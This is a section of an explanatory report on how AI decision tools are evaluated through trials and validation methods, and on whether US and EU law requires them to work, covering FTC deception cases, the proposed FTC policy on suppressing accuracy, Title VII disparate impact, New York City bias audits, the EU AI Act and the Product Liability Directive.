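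Random assignment doesn't fix every problem. Decision tools often have small effects, so trials must be large. A trial needs about 23,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 4% to 3.5% at the usual 5% significance level. A judge who sees scores in only some cases may apply what they learn from them to the others, which would hide part of the effect. Results can also change when a programme expands. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health service that did well in a pilot but failed in a larger trial because its few staff took longer to reach each patient.

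Withholding help at random is sometimes unethical. If a tool recommends help only for people who score above a cut-off, researchers can instead compare people just above it with people just below. The two groups should be similar apart from the help, but the comparison provides little evidence about anyone far from the cut-off.

A trial's outcome measure may itself be a proxy. If researchers measure how quickly doctors order antibiotics, they can show that a sepsis alert speeds up treatment but not that it saves lives. A trial of ordinary size also doesn't reveal rare harms, so a hospital has to keep monitoring the tool afterwards.

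This evidence is mostly missing for newer systems. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 registered studies, reports almost no prospective evaluations of generative and semi-autonomous AI in healthcare.

The table lists the faults that each method can detect. A dash means that the method is poorly suited to that kind of fault.

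| Method | Bias | Ineffectiveness | Unreliability | Unsafety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing down the construct | A definition that ignores one group's needs | A target unrelated to the goal | – | Harms that the target leaves out |
| Comparing several proxies | A gap between groups that appears on only some proxies | A score unrelated to other signs of the construct | Repeated measurements that disagree | – |
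| Coston's test | A score that predicts a protected trait better than the goal | A score that mainly predicts something else | – | – |
| Sample with a better measure | Label error that differs between groups | People in need whom the score misses | Cheap measurements that vary for similar cases | Dangerous errors, if they are common |
| Sensitivity analysis | A fairness result that depends on a doubtful assumption | An accuracy result that depends on one | – | – |
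| External validation | Poor accuracy for groups missing from the training data | Predictions that fail in a new setting | Accuracy that varies by place or time | Missed emergencies in a new setting |
| Silent trial | Unequal errors on live cases | Alerts that come too late to help | Broken data connections and delays | Dangerous advice, before anyone follows it |
| Randomised trial | Benefits or harms that differ between groups | No improvement in outcomes | Effects that vary between users, if the trial is large | Harms from using the tool, unless they are rare |

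## Does the law require AI systems to work?

A developer who runs none of these tests may still be acting legally. In the United States, the laws in this section mostly concern whether a seller's claims are true and whether a tool puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The European Union will also require some AI systems to be accurate enough for their purpose, but it has postponed that requirement until at least December 2027.

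Suppose a company sells a hiring tool that gives every applicant a random score. The table shows how five laws would treat it.

| Law | What it tests | Is the random hiring tool legal? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Whether a company misleads its customers | Not if the seller claims or implies that the scores predict job performance |
| Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act | Whether a hiring practice disadvantages a protected group without a job-related reason | Usually, because random scores favour no group |
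| New York City's Local Law 144 | Whether the employer has had a bias audit and published the results | Yes, after an audit and notice to applicants |
| EU AI Act | Whether the developer has managed risks, examined its data and achieved suitable accuracy | No, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Whether a defective product caused injury or certain other damage | The directive doesn't cover losing a job offer |

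### Claims that a product works

Section 5 prohibits deceptive business practices. To win a case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, must show that a claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, notes that the FTC doesn't have to show that any particular customer was misled. Sellers also need evidence for their claims when they make them. A company that advertises a guess about its product's accuracy can therefore break the law even if the guess is right.

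Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-generated text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found that it was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose text, where a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Workado also said that it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing.

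An order that became final in August 2025 requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work. It doesn't require Workado to improve them, so the company could keep selling the same tool with an honest description, though few people would pay for a detector advertised as 53% accurate.

Evolv sold schools security scanners that it said used AI to detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. The FTC alleged that the scanners missed some weapons and raised alarms over ordinary school items. In October 2022, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. When the school made the scanner more sensitive to catch knives, its false alarm rate was 50%. The November 2024 settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

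IntelliVision said that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market and had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, plus computer-made variations of those images, rather than on millions of faces as advertised. A claim of zero bias is very hard to support, because even if a company tested 300 people from one group and found no errors, the true error rate for that group could still be about 1%.

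All three companies settled, so no court tested the allegations. But the cases support the view of Raji and colleagues that a seller's claim is often easy to check. They also show that Section 5 is a limited remedy for a tool that doesn't work, because the FTC has to find a stated or implied claim that the tool fails to meet. The FTC could accuse IntelliVision of making a false claim about bias only because the company had mentioned bias.

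### What the 2025 AI Action Plan changed

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not rest on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the FTC to review its existing orders and try to change or cancel any that imposed such a burden. DiResta, in *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, gives Rytr, which sold a writing assistant, as the main example. The FTC had issued an order against Rytr on the grounds that customers could use the assistant to produce fake reviews, but it has since set that order aside.

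Unlike the Rytr case, which concerned how customers might misuse a product, the Workado case concerned whether the product did what its seller said. The FTC kept pursuing cases like Workado after the plan came out. It made the Workado order final a month later, and a few days after that it sued Air AI over claims about how much customers could earn with its conversational AI. So the plan narrowed the FTC's work on AI but did not allow companies to exaggerate.

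### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed applying its deception standard to how companies design AI, as well as to what they claim about it. The FTC (2026) explained in its announcement that President Trump had ordered a statement on state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. Both FTC commissioners voted to seek comments.

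The FTC reasons that AI companies have spent years presenting their products, openly or by implication, as giving the best answers that technology and resources allow, and that people have come to trust those answers. According to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC cites one developer's finding that more than 90% of the time, consumers accept AI outputs without checking them. The FTC concludes that a company is probably deceiving consumers if it secretly trains its model to put some other aim ahead of accuracy. Its examples include a model trained to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts and a company that suppresses accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'".

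Under the proposal, a model that hallucinates because of technical limits doesn't violate Section 5 merely by being wrong. Companies may also block illegal content and guard against cyberattacks. They may put other aims ahead of accuracy if they clearly tell users they are doing so. According to a law firm's summary (Mondaq, 2026), a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and the notice must be more prominent the further the system departs from what users expect.

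The FTC applies the same reasoning to state laws. It says Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act could push companies to change correct outputs to avoid unequal results between groups. Under the proposal, obeying such a law would not excuse a company from Section 5, and federal law would override state law where the two conflict. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) notes that the FTC's criticism of Colorado's act refers to the original version.

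### Accurate at predicting what?

The FTC's argument is strongest when the labels are sound. The clinic in an earlier example would find fewer tumours if it divided its scans equally between older and younger patients. A clinic might choose to do that, but if the software company made the choice and told nobody, the clinic could reasonably say the company had misled it.

The argument is harder to apply when the label is a disputed proxy. Suppose the maker of the American health algorithm changes the label from spending to chronic conditions, partly to treat Black patients more fairly. The company has given up accuracy for equity if accuracy means predicting spending. But if accuracy means finding sick people, the results of Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the change made the model more accurate.

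The second meaning fits the FTC's reasoning better, because the agency says consumers expect a system to pursue the objective they use it for. A hospital that wants to find sick patients gets closer to that objective with the new label. But the company would have to prove this with evidence about illness. A competitor that kept the spending label might have an easier time, because it could argue that its errors resulted from limited data and so fell outside the proposal. It could still face an ordinary deception case if it claimed that its model found the sickest patients.

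The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argue in a joint comment that accuracy is easy to understand in medical diagnosis, where there is "clear ground truth", less clear when software judges job applicants, and incoherent as a description of a language model's behaviour as a whole. Their account of medicine is too optimistic, since the measured accuracy of Epic's second sepsis model depended on how researchers defined sepsis. They concede that individual facts in a language model's answer can be right or wrong. The FTC therefore has room to act in some cases, such as when a model is trained to give a false date, but not to judge which overall balance of facts and opinions is accurate.

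### Objections to the proposal

In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen objects that models have no natural state from which developers depart. It points out that a model trained only to predict text isn't reliably truthful, and that developers make it more so by steering it. The firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. Two added Henry Ford and one added Einstein, but neither choice replaced a correct answer that had been suppressed.

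ZwillGen also questions the line between design choices and technical errors. Developers decide how confident a model should be before it gives an answer instead of "I don't know." Kalai and colleagues showed that rewarding a model for guessing leads to more false answers, so some hallucinations result partly from a design choice. The FTC could reply that a company that rewards guessing is still trying to give useful answers and has no hidden aim. But then the FTC's case would depend on the developer's motive as well as on how far the answers depart from what users expect.

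People also disagree about whether reducing bias makes a system less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the consumer law group NCLC accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias reduces accuracy. This seems to overstate the proposal, which concerns systems steered away from accuracy without disclosure. Still, a company that can't predict which corrections the FTC will object to may decide it is safer to make none. ZwillGen cites face recognition as a case where correcting bias improved accuracy.

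The joint comment's main objection is constitutional. The three groups argue that choosing how a model responds is a form of expression, which the First Amendment protects from government control, and that the FTC would decide which views count as accurate. They imagine the same policy applied to newspapers, which also say they aim to report the truth. They warn that a future commission with different politics could use this power against what models say about vaccines or climate science.

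They also object to the remedy. Normally, a company that makes a false claim has to stop making it. Under the proposal, it would have to rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of the claim, or publish a disclaimer about its own ideology. The FTC cites no survey of what users expect, although its footnotes show that companies make different promises. xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

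The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, is more sympathetic to the FTC's aims in its *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”* (2026). It agrees that differing state laws are a burden, saying that more than 1,800 AI bills are pending nationwide, most of them in the states, and that companies can't build fifty versions of a chatbot. But it wants Congress to address the problem, and opposes what it calls "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC.

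The critics mostly accept that the FTC should punish false claims. ZwillGen wants the FTC to ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence. The joint comment suggests that benchmark results could support claims developers already make, but says many benchmarks are not yet good enough to be compulsory. Punishing false claims would cover a chatbot that its maker advertised as neutral but secretly trained to favour one party. It would also help in disputes over proxies, because the company's own claims would determine what the model had to be accurate about.

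The FTC does not appear to have finalised its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The official entry lists it as proposed, with no effective date, and Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* still described it as proposed in mid-September. Even a final version would be guidance on how the FTC interprets Section 5 and would not have the force of law.

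### Why employers seldom have to prove that a hiring tool works

In American employment law, an employer usually has to justify a hiring test only after somebody shows that it disadvantages a protected group. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general aptitude tests for its better jobs, and these requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. White employees hired earlier were doing the jobs satisfactorily without meeting the requirements. The Court ruled that requirements with this effect must relate to the job, even if the employer doesn't intend to discriminate.

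Congress later wrote this rule into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a *disparate impact*, meaning it disproportionately excludes people of one race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, but which the employer refuses to adopt. If the applicant can't show a disparate impact, the employer doesn't have to show that the practice is job related.

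The law follows this order because Title VII prohibits discrimination, and an employer who chooses people badly but treats all groups alike isn't discriminating. Federal guidelines from 1978 therefore explicitly exempted selection methods without an adverse impact from the requirement for validity studies.

This can put the burden of proof on the employer with the better tool. Suppose one employer's test predicts performance well but passes 50% of men and 35% of women. Another employer scores applicants at random and passes half of each sex. Only the first employer is likely to have to produce a validity study. A vendor that wants to avoid that expense may find it easier to equalise the pass rates than to show that its scores predict performance.

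An employer that has to prove a test is job-related still needs a proxy for job performance. The 1978 guidelines allowed employers to use a study comparing test scores with a measure of success at work, such as supervisors' ratings. They also warned that ratings can be unfair to some groups, and told employers to keep the test scores from influencing supervisors' judgements. An employer that ignored this warning might show only that its test scores matched its managers' prejudices.

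Federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact cases. An April 2025 executive order told them to give such cases low priority. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* says that the agency will no longer bring them and never had the authority to do so. The FTC argues that almost any policy affects groups differently, so companies resort to racial balancing to protect themselves. It also calls the four-fifths rule a "suspect" method, and quotes a June 2026 Justice Department opinion that the government may not coerce employers into hiring decisions motivated by race. The FTC will continue to bring cases of intentional discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

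American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that disparate impact remains part of Title VII, which neither an agency nor the president can repeal. Applicants can therefore still sue. But with fewer government cases, employers will less often have to show that their tests predict anything, because they have that duty only after someone proves a disparity.

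### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants before using the tool.

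The city's rules define the calculation. If the tool simply passes or rejects people, the auditor works out the share of each group that it passes. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group scoring above the median for all applicants. Then

impact ratio = the group's rate / the rate of the group with the highest rate

Auditors calculate impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them. Suppose 600 men and 400 women apply, and 330 of the men (55%) and 170 of the women (42.5%) score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 42.5/55, or about 0.77. The employer has to publish this ratio but can keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum. If the tool assigned scores at random, about half of each sex would score above the median and the ratio would be close to 1.

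In effect, the city adopted the first step of the Title VII test, requiring figures that might reveal a disparity, but left out the second, which concerns evidence that the scores are job-related. The omission follows from the law's definition of a bias audit, which centres on disparate impact. A published ratio of 0.77 could help an applicant begin a Title VII case, and the employer might then have to defend the tool's validity. A ratio near 1 doesn't give applicants that help, even if the scores are useless.

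An employer that has never used a tool can rely on an audit of other employers' data, so the figures it publishes may not reflect its own applicants. For example, a tool may treat men and women alike when they apply for warehouse jobs but not when they apply for accounting jobs.

### Accuracy as a legal duty in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires certain systems to perform well whether or not anyone has shown a disparity. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, assessing people's creditworthiness and triaging emergency patients. What such a system must do depends on its *intended purpose*, which the act defines by the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales materials. If the invented triage company promises in its brochure to identify the patients who most need urgent care, that promise helps define the purpose for which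 the tool must be accurate.

Under Article 9, providers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to repeat this throughout the system's life and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The risks include those from foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital not following the instructions fully.

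Article 10 requires data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must examine the data for biases that could endanger people or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". This requirement is the closest any of these laws comes to addressing label error directly. The triage company would have to state its assumption that intensive care admission represents urgent need, so an inspector could at least dispute it.

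Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance over the system's lifetime. Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use. The act doesn't set a numerical threshold, and the appropriate level could hardly be the same for a CV screener and a sepsis alarm. A provider could still report an excellent AUC for predicting the proxy rather than the outcome it stands for. To show that this is insufficient, an authority would have to read Article 15 together with Article 10 and the claims in the provider's brochure.

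Most providers of the listed high-risk systems can assess their own compliance without an outside examiner. Articles 9, 10 and 15 also do not require evidence that a system is effective. A provider could satisfy them with a system that warns doctors accurately but only after they have begun treatment, unless its intended purpose includes warning them early.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems listed by their use, such as hiring tools, and a year later for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

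Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Legislators chose a ban partly because of the systems' limited reliability and serious doubts about their scientific basis. They also cited the risk of discrimination and the imbalance of power between employers and staff, so the ban would still have some justification if the software improved.

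### Liability when a system causes harm

The new EU Product Liability Directive deals with harm after it has happened. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale. They must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so. For such a product, a failure to work can be evidence that it was unsafe. A smoke alarm that never sounds harms nobody directly, but people who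 relied on it may die in a fire. If a patient died after a triage tool gave a low score, the family could likewise argue that the tool's failure made it unsafe, but they would have to show that earlier treatment would probably have saved the patient.

A family could find it very hard to prove a fault inside a complicated model, so the directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant has shown that this is likely.

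The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination on their own. An applicant rejected by a hiring tool that chose at random would have no claim under the directive. Neither would the employer that bought the tool, although the employer might be able to sue the seller for breach of contract.
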